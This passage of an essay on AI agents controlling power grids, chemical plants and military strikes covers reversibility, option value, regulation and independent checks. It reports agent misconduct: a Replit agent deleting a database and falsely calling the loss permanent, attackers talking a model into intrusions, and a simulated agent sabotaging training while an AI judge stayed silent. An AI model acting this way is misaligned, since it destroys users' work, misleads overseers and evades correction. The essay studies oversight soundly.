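Now suppose other lines have failed and this one has to carry their power, but there is no short circuit. The current rises to 2,000 amperes and the voltage falls to 180,000 volts, so the relay calculates an impedance of 90 ohms. If zone 3 covers anything below 100 ohms, the relay will disconnect a line that could have carried the load for longer. (Real relays also measure the angle between voltage and current, which helps to distinguish a heavy load from a short circuit but is not always enough.) Disconnecting the line keeps it safe, but its power then moves to the remaining lines and may overload those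 too.

A short circuit requires action within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a human or for a language model that takes several seconds to answer. An overloaded line heats up and sags more slowly, which often leaves the control room minutes to increase output from a power station closer to the demand or to cut off some customers (load-shedding). These choices involve many breakers and competing needs, so an AI agent could be much more useful here than as a replacement for a relay.

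### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had about an hour to deal with an overload and did almost nothing. Their alarm software had stopped working at 14:14 without their noticing. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of the company's main lines failed after touching trees. Neighbouring companies and power stations phoned to report trouble, and the operator of the Perry nuclear plant warned, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and thought the problem was on somebody else's network. They began to recognise the problem at about 15:45, but still did not shed load.

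At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which was overloaded but had no short circuit. Seven minutes later more than 508 generating units had shut down, and the blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. Some areas had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimates the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. In 2012 Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the outage.

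The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. The amount needed had grown quickly as more lines failed, so a smaller cut would have been enough earlier. The operators had the authority to cut demand, and their careers and reputations were at stake, but those stakes did not help because the operators did not know what was happening.

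Automatic control worsened the blackout in some ways and limited it in others. Zone 3 relays sped up the cascade, even though the one on the Sammis-Star line worked as designed. Once lines and generators were disconnecting each other across several states, no human could have stopped the cascade. But automatic load-shedding helped most of New England keep its power. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load before the cascade began.

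An AI agent might have helped without controlling anything. Although the alarms had failed, FirstEnergy's computers sent accurate data to neighbouring control rooms all afternoon. An agent that compared this data with the operators' screens could have pointed out the first failed line soon after 15:05. If it had relied on the alarm software, it would have missed the failure, as the operators did.

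### An overheating reactor

Many chemical reactions give off heat and go faster as they warm up. As a rough guide, the heat might double with every 10°C, while a cooling system's capacity rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the cooling water. Suppose the reaction produces 100 kilowatts at 80°C, when the cooling can remove 150, and 200 kilowatts at 90°C, when the cooling can remove only 175. Between 87 and 88°C, the reaction starts to produce more heat than the cooling can remove, and the temperature runs away.

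An engineer might therefore set the shutdown system to close the feed valve and turn the cooling to full at 84°C. If the temperature keeps rising, the system adds a chemical that stops the reaction but ruins the batch. As a last resort, a relief valve opens to prevent the tank from bursting, and the gas should go to equipment that burns or neutralises it.

Waiting for a person to act can be fatal. In December 2007 an operator at T2 Laboratories in Florida noticed that a reactor's cooling was not working properly and had a colleague phone the owners. About ten minutes later the reactor exploded, killing four people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the reactor had no backup cooling and that its pressure relief was inadequate for a runaway reaction. Automatic systems also depend on their owners to maintain them. When toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984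 and killed thousands of people, the plant's refrigeration was switched off and its flare was out of service.

An AI agent could act earlier than the shutdown system. At 70°C, it might detect a sign of trouble, such as a pump drawing slightly more current than usual, and slow the feed half an hour before the temperature became dangerous. If it was wrong, the plant would lose a little production. Letting the agent raise the 84°C setting would be much riskier, because a mistake there could disable the protection against all its other mistakes.

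An action can be much more dangerous in one direction than in the other. Opening a breaker and closing it again may take the same command, but closing it can electrocute someone repairing the line.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | What happens while waiting for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | Yes, often within seconds | Equipment may burn out, and the fault may spread |
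| Cut off a district to relieve an overload | Power can return, but a patient who died cannot | Safe for some minutes, then a wider blackout |
| Reconnect a line that a crew may be repairing | No, if it kills someone | Usually little, if other lines can carry the load |
| Close the reactor's feed valve | Yes, though the batch may be lost | The reaction may run away |
| Release toxic gas to save the tank | No | The tank may burst and release all of it |
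| Send wrongly treated water to homes | No, once people have drunk it | Little, until stored water runs low |

Requiring a human to approve every irreversible action would work for the repair crew and the drinking water, but not for the bursting tank, because doing nothing there is also irreversible.

### Agents that damaged live systems

Most of the public evidence about what agents do with real controls comes from computing. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had protected the database only with an instruction, and the agent still had the access needed to delete it. The agent falsely reported that the deletion was permanent, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable data.

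In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked, and the files overwrote one another. An agent in a water plant could make the same mistake by ordering a valve to close and assuming it had closed. Shutdown systems often have a separate sensor that reports a valve's actual position.

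Broad permissions also contributed to the Amazon outage of December 2025, and failed containment contributed to the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Companies don't publish how many commands their agents carry out safely, so nobody can calculate a failure rate like the one for the shutdown valve. Computing companies also usually have backups, which can't undo harm to a river or a person.

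### Official advice on AI in industrial control

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia and five other countries. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Under the second, a company should check whether an established technology would already do the job.

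The guidance treats some kinds of AI as more suitable than others. Predictive programs that learn from sensor data typically run close to the machinery, where they might predict that a generator will fail in 30 days. Language models typically run in business networks, on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

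Where AI does control equipment, the agencies want companies to limit what it can do without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend requiring a person to step in when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor. If the AI fails, control should return to conventional automation or manual operation. An AI system that only receives data cannot open a breaker, and the agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network.

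Returning to manual operation works only if people can still do it. The guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, for which they have had little practice. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings, vibration and their own senses. An electricity company could also have its engineers run the network without the agent for one shift a month. This would be somewhat less efficient, but it would test whether they can still operate it manually.

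The advice is sensible but voluntary. It also leaves the operator to decide the hardest cases, because it does not specify how much automatic control is too much or how quickly a person must be able to respond.

### Growing dependence

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still have. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, leaving "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". Adoption could then become hard to reverse, even if every individual action could be undone, because a company that has dismissed its night shift can't switch off the agent and run the network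 by hand.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. An agent that helps to restart a grid after a blackout would be useless if the same blackout had cut off its data centre. An electricity company could run a smaller model on its own premises with emergency power, or keep a plan for restarting the grid without AI.

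Many current uses of AI in infrastructure carry much less risk than giving it control. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that American officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. A wrong answer in this work may waste an engineer's time or leave a weakness undiscovered, but it does not operate any equipment. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that companies are adopting AI in industrial plants faster than they are installing security monitoring. Lee has an interest in this conclusion because he runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring. However, the failed alarms in Ohio support his general point.

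### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act does not require them to approve each action, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough.

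These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, according to timetables from the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*) and the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, also redefined "safety component". The definition excludes systems used only for efficiency, convenience or automation unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Even if an electricity company described its agent as a tool for reducing energy losses, the agent would probably be a safety component if it could cut off power to a district where patients depend on ventilators.

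A larger gap is that the duties will apply to a system that enters service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private electricity company could therefore install an agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years, although replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

### Binding rules in the United States

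American grid rules regulate the power company and its equipment, whatever software it uses. The rules were voluntary in 2003. The Task Force recommended making them mandatory, with substantial penalties, and Congress passed a law to do this in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now writes the standards, a federal commission approves them, and violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. These penalties apply even if nobody is harmed, unlike the liability an operator may face after an accident.

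One standard addresses the fault that spread the blackout. It generally requires companies to set the relays on major lines so that they do not disconnect a line carrying less than 150% of its rated load. The Sammis-Star line was carrying about 120% when its relay disconnected it. Other standards require companies to investigate incorrect relay operations, keep trees away from lines, and staff their control rooms with certified operators who can shed load. An agent cannot hold an operator's certificate, so a company that used an agent would still need a qualified person on duty, though that person would not have to approve every automatic action.

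The standards mainly cover the high-voltage network and leave out most local distribution. A breaker that supplies one district of a city may therefore fall outside them, even if a hospital depends on it. Water systems are even less protected. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and industry groups sued. Chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances must analyse the safety effects of changes to their equipment or process technology. That should include putting an agent in control of a reactor.

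### Giving an agent limited control

Google has shown that a company can leave some infrastructure to AI. Since 2018 a machine-learning system has controlled the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best settings within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks these settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can return to conventional automation at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

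The system is not a general-purpose agent. Its task suits automatic control unusually well because temperatures change slowly, a poor choice usually wastes only some electricity, and a tested fallback is always available.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general principle in 2001. A complex controller runs the process while a simple, thoroughly tested one monitors it and takes over before the process becomes unrecoverable. In the chemical plant, an agent could adjust the feed and cooling freely below 84°C, and the shutdown system would take over at that temperature. If the shutdown system could correct every mistake that matters, engineers would not need to know how often the agent makes mistakes, and the agent's lack of a personal stake would make little difference.

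This is harder to arrange for a power grid, where no single number marks the limit of safe operation. A separate program could simulate each switching action the agent proposes, then simulate the loss of every other line in turn, and reject the action if any remaining line would exceed its emergency limit. Grid operators already use such simulations, but in 2003 one of the tools used by the regional coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy gave wrong results because it treated a failed line as still in service. The checking program would need its own readings from the lines, because an agent that could edit the record of which lines were working could get an unsafe action approved.

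## Should an agent's authority depend on whether its actions can be undone?

In a chemical plant, a shutdown system can correct an agent's mistakes before they hurt anyone, but nothing can undo a mistaken air strike, so any check has to come first, and checking takes time. Several engineers and military writers therefore propose that an agent should act freely where its mistakes are easy to undo and wait for a person where they are not. Economics provides the argument for waiting and a way to work out how much delay to accept.

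### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect decisions such as whether to develop a piece of land. A landowner who leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it cannot undo that if a botanist later discovers that a valuable plant grew there. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value that a simple comparison of the average benefits of clearing and preserving leaves out.

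Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for this value. In simplified form, it is

*value of waiting* = *expected result of choosing after learning the facts* − *expected result of the best choice made without them*

Leaving aside the disadvantages of delay, the value of waiting for information cannot be negative, because someone who learns the facts can still do what they would have done anyway. Fisher points out that waiting has value only if it brings information and the decision-maker can still act on it. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even an army that cared only about average outcomes would sometimes have reason to wait.

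The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that is about to do something irreversible. Say that a right action gains 10, a wrong one loses 100, and the agent is right 95% of the time. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Now let the agent wait, at a cost of 2, for a check that reveals the truth. It goes ahead in the 95% of cases where the action is right and does nothing in the others, which is worth

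0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5

Waiting is better even though the agent is nearly always right. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it pays to wait whenever waiting costs less than 5. Real checks miss some errors, and the general rule is to wait if

*cost of waiting* < *chance of a mistake* × *share of mistakes the check catches* × *harm from a mistake*

If a reviewer approves every right action but catches only 40% of the wrong ones, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, so review has no net benefit if the delay causes a loss of 2.

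| What the check does | Harm from a mistake | Highest cost of waiting worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake | 100 | 5 |
| Catches 40% of mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Catches 40% of mistakes, but also refuses 5% of right actions | 100 | About 1.5 |
| Catches 40% of mistakes | 10, because someone can repair the damage | 0.2 |
| Reveals nothing new | 100 | 0 |

*Quasi-option value*, part of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. An hour's delay before a strike is therefore worth much more if a patrol can report on the building in the meantime.

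Someone has to choose a number to represent the harm, and no number for a death will satisfy everyone. The rule is still useful when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other. If a suspected weapons store will still be there tomorrow, a day's delay does little harm, and almost any value placed on the lives of the people inside would justify a proper check.

### Sorting actions by how easily people can reverse them

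*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, lists five properties that should limit how far a company automates an action: the severity of the harm, reversibility, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. It ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". A general's approval does not make a strike easier to reverse. As *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes, whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself and how difficult it is to reverse in practice, not on who authorised it.

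It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for a true undo. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must already have the power to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Suppose a targeting agent wrongly changes a building's database entry from "clinic" to "unknown". An analyst can restore the old entry if the database keeps previous versions. But if a planner has already copied the wrong entry into a target list, correcting the database will not protect the clinic.

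Restoring an earlier state can also do harm. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but erased work somebody else had added since.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes. The lowest covers actions that only read information, the next covers changes the agent can reverse exactly, and the highest includes sending content to outsiders, because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. Any action the software does not recognise also goes into the highest class. Of the 536 agent tools in their draft list, 62% fall into the lowest class and 21% into the highest.

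These labels are less certain than the percentages make them look. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the list, and 67 of the other 73 were more cautious. Some of the disagreement was over whether to assume an outsider might have seen the change. An army that adopted this kind of scheme would have to settle such questions before giving an agent any authority.

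The rule for waiting implies that an agent's authority should be graded by how easily its actions can be undone. Even a short delay does more harm than it prevents when mistakes are easy to repair, but a long delay may be justified when they can't be repaired.

| Harm from a mistake | What the agent may do | In the headquarters | In the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily undone | Act freely | Request more drone images | Compare plans in a simulator |
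| Repairable at some cost | Act after a delay, or notify staff who can reverse it | Reroute supply trucks | Change a power station's output |
| Irreversible | Propose, and wait for a human decision | Strike a building | Reconnect a line that a crew may be repairing |

Some scientific computing software already uses a version of this approach. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software in which agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to submit a computing job or write files elsewhere. The designers restricted access to other folders because an agent could otherwise edit its own settings to change what it may do without permission. Someone could reverse that edit in seconds, but the agent might already have done something irreversible. For the same reason, changes to a targeting agent's permissions should be treated with the highest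 level of caution, as should the strike itself.

An agent's authority should depend on the impact of its actions as well as on whether they can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action, such as a short power cut, can do serious harm before anyone repairs it or pays compensation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by their impact as well. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This also helps reviewers stay attentive, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

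An agent often needs less authority to investigate than to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that a user first authorise limited exploration, and that the agent make a separate request if its plan needs more access. In the headquarters, the agent could gather new images of the building immediately, so the officer would have them to consider when the agent requested a strike.

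### When no approval comes

A rule that the agent must wait for approval does not settle what happens if nobody answers. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, proposed that the system pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if approval does not arrive. With a human on the loop, by contrast, the system goes ahead unless someone stops it.

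Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the AI model to enforce the pause, preferably with hardware that the model does not control. If the mechanism does not process language, attackers cannot persuade it with false claims. The proposal responds to a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations.

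The proposal also ties the agent's authority to the target. A system could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without a person's approval, but would need it for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. It would hand the decision to a person if its inputs became less trustworthy or its proposed action did not match its own assessment.

When nobody answers, the system should abort if the expected loss from a wrong action exceeds the expected gain from a right one. In the earlier example, acting unchecked is worth 4.5 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the system should act. If a wrong action lost 1,000 instead of 100, acting unchecked would be worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, and the system should abort. The two choices are worth the same when a wrong action loses 190, or nineteen times what a right one gains. Aborting by default therefore suits actions whose possible harm is very large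 compared with their benefit, which probably include most planned strikes on buildings where civilians may be present.

This default has a real military disadvantage, because an enemy could stop every attack that needed approval by jamming the radio link. But under the opposite default, the same jamming would remove the commander from the decision when the system's information might also be out of date.

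Oktenli's mechanism ensures that someone says yes, but not that they have looked at the evidence.

### Separating the proposer, the approver and the auditor

An agent that approves its own proposal adds no check on it. DeBardeleben would divide the work because an agent does not bear the consequences of its choices (accountability asymmetry). In the failing physics simulation, one process would draft a change and a critic would examine it alongside the diagnostic evidence. Sensitive changes would need further approval, the program that carried them out would run only in a restricted area, and an auditor would later review the whole record. For the strike, an agent might propose the building, an officer with separate information would approve or refuse, and an inspector outside the chain of command would review each month's decisions.

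The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a precedent for limiting authority over irreversible actions. It forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and in a missile launch centre two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule works well against a single rogue or confused officer, because a second officer is unlikely to have the same bad intention or confusion at the same time. It gives much less protection against a mistake that both would make, such as accepting a false order that looks genuine.

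AI checkers are especially likely to share mistakes with the agent they check. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and did not report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

A check can become much less effective if the checker shares even some of the agent's flaws. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time and an independent checker would miss 10% of its mistakes. Then 0.5% of the agent's actions are mistakes that get through. If half of the agent's mistakes instead come from a flaw that the checker shares, the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so the proportion rises to 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 2.75%, more than five times as many. By the earlier rule, the highest cost at which the check is worthwhile falls from 4.5 to 2.25.

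Buying the checker from another company helps only partly, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. DeBardeleben thinks the checker is most separate from the acting model when it runs on independently built software, uses different information and has separate authority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that engineers measure how independent a learned checker is from the acting model before relying on it. A simple program that compares a target's coordinates with a current list of hospitals may be a better check than a second language model that reads the first one's summary.

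The auditor's job is to look for changes that no single approval would reveal. An agent's permissions may grow a little each week while its records become less complete, even if there was a sensible reason for each step. DeBardeleben suggests asking whether the agent's reach is expanding and whether the institution could still reconstruct and undo what the agent has done.

### Harm that builds up in small steps

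*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an agent that manages a university research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when her calendar is full or the topic seems minor, and each refusal is reasonable. But after a week, most of the refusals have gone to students seeking supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The leader would never have chosen that result. Similarly, an agent may do no harm by forwarding an unpublished manuscript to one colleague, but after half a dozen such messages the work is no longer confidential.

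Graded authority based on single actions would not catch this. If the leader reviewed every message, she would have no reason to use an agent, and if she only looked at the overall pattern, she would see the harm after it had happened. Baum and colleagues argue that she must do more of the work beforehand, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes an agenda that states

- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first when they conflict,
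- what it may and may not do,
- which values and commitments it should weigh in unclear cases,
- when it must stop and ask.

The agent then works within the agenda, and afterwards the leader inspects the pattern of its decisions and revises what she wrote. The refused students would show her that she cared more about supervision than her instructions implied. Baum and colleagues call this repeated cycle a spiral because each round should make the agenda more precise. Meanwhile, she owes the people affected by the agent's actions an explanation, even if she is not to blame.

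To support anticipatory oversight, the software must represent the agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another and have exceptions, keep records in which a person can see patterns, and apply revisions quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think the evidence suggests that deployed agents do not yet meet these conditions. They conclude that people should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that its software cannot support.

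They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A headquarters might write an impressive document, hold its monthly inspection and change nothing. Their framework makes this easier to recognise but does not prevent it.

The spiral is better suited to managing a calendar than to fighting a war, because a research leader can apologise to her students and rebook meetings after a mistake, while lessons from the first month's strikes come too late for the people killed. A commander would have to run the early rounds in simulation, which Baum and colleagues suggest as a way to test a draft agenda. Their account also covers only one person overseeing one or more agents. It leaves aside institutions, shared oversight, and agents that negotiate with each other, all of which a military headquarters may involve.

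Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes scoring each action by a military agent from 0 to 1 for irreversibility. The agent must stop for new authorisation when its scores add up to a budget set by the commander. In Sahoo's imagined surveillance mission, eight drones have a budget of 5 each but share a joint budget of 25, so they cannot all use their full allowance. A drone that misses a scheduled report to its operator may take only reversible actions until contact resumes.

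The budget would catch some gradual build-ups that checks on individual actions miss. But because no action can score more than 1, a drone with a budget of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to stop. A killing would therefore need its own approval, whatever remained in the budget. Adding scores also fails when actions are dangerous only in combination.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for one such combination. Reading private data and sending a message may each be harmless, but together they can leak the data. Their rule requires approval for outgoing messages once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They applied it to records of earlier tests in which attackers tried to misdirect an agent. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguished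 reading from writing. Over 1,209 ordinary tasks, it would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

All eleven extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The replay also could not show what an agent would have done after a refusal, such as trying another route. Still, the result suggests that a rule about sequences can add protection with few extra interruptions when people know the dangerous combination in advance. The refused students are a harder case because nobody had anticipated that pattern.

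### When waiting does the damage

Delay can itself be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science may avoid spending that a government could not recover, but lets warming and its damage increase in the meantime. In the more extreme case of a ship under missile attack, waiting to identify the missile has no value by Fisher's standard if the crew will identify it only when it is too late to fire.

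The rule still applies to some defensive systems. Suppose that a missile strike would do 500 units of harm and that shooting down an airliner by mistake would do 1,000. In the middle of a battle, a fast object approaching the ship may have a 95% chance of being a missile. Waiting would risk an expected harm of 0.95 × 500 = 475 to prevent one of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the ship should fire. Near a civilian air route on a quiet day, the chance might be 2%. Waiting would risk an expected harm of 10 to prevent one of 980, so the ship should wait.

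The two situations leave the same few seconds for a decision, but people can tell them apart hours beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that when an action must happen faster than a competent person could review it, people cannot approve each action and can only choose whether to automate it at all. On the ship, the captain therefore decides when to switch on automatic fire, which directions it covers, and how fast an object must be moving before the gun engages it. A relay's designers likewise make their decision long before the short circuit.

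A reversible action can sometimes give people time to decide whether to take an irreversible one. The ship might turn away or release decoys, and an agent in a control room might reduce demand slightly while an engineer considers whether to cut off a district. Engineers could require an agent to try such measures first, provided this leaves enough time for the stronger action to work.

### Rivals who do not wait

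An army that waits for approval may lose to one that does not. An article in The Cipher Brief, a security publication, argues that commanders will need autonomous systems to survive on a modern battlefield, partly because fast operations deny the enemy time to recover. CSIS urges the American military to catch up faster on the kind of software that Ukraine and Russia already use to coordinate their forces. In the earlier example, if a faster enemy increased the harm of waiting from 2 to 6, even a perfect check would no longer be worth the delay.

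Speed can also raise the harm from a mistake. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports on an essay co-written by David Petraeus, which warns that autonomous weapons on both sides could respond to each other and escalate within minutes, without any commander intending it. If this risk of escalation raised the expected harm of a wrong action from 100 to 300, a perfect check would be worth a delay that caused up to 15 in harm. The argument for speed is therefore strongest in a battle that has already begun, far from civilians, and weakest in a tense standoff where one mistaken shot could start a war. The Cipher Brief article similarly allows for commanders to grant more or less authority according to the risk.

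Most of an agent's work would not have to slow down. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences. Most of that work was software engineering. A system that selects targets would take a higher proportion of irreversible actions, but even it could search, compare and plan at full speed and wait only before the strike. Oktenli, who rejects slowing everything to human speed, argues that limits of this kind would make commanders more willing to use autonomous systems because they could be confident of what the systems would not do.

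That reasoning may persuade a cautious army, but not one that is losing. Electricity companies are also tempted to skip checks to save money, but a regulator can remove that temptation by imposing the same checks on all of them. Rival armies have no regulator, so each has to decide how much speed to give up for checks without knowing whether the other has done the same.
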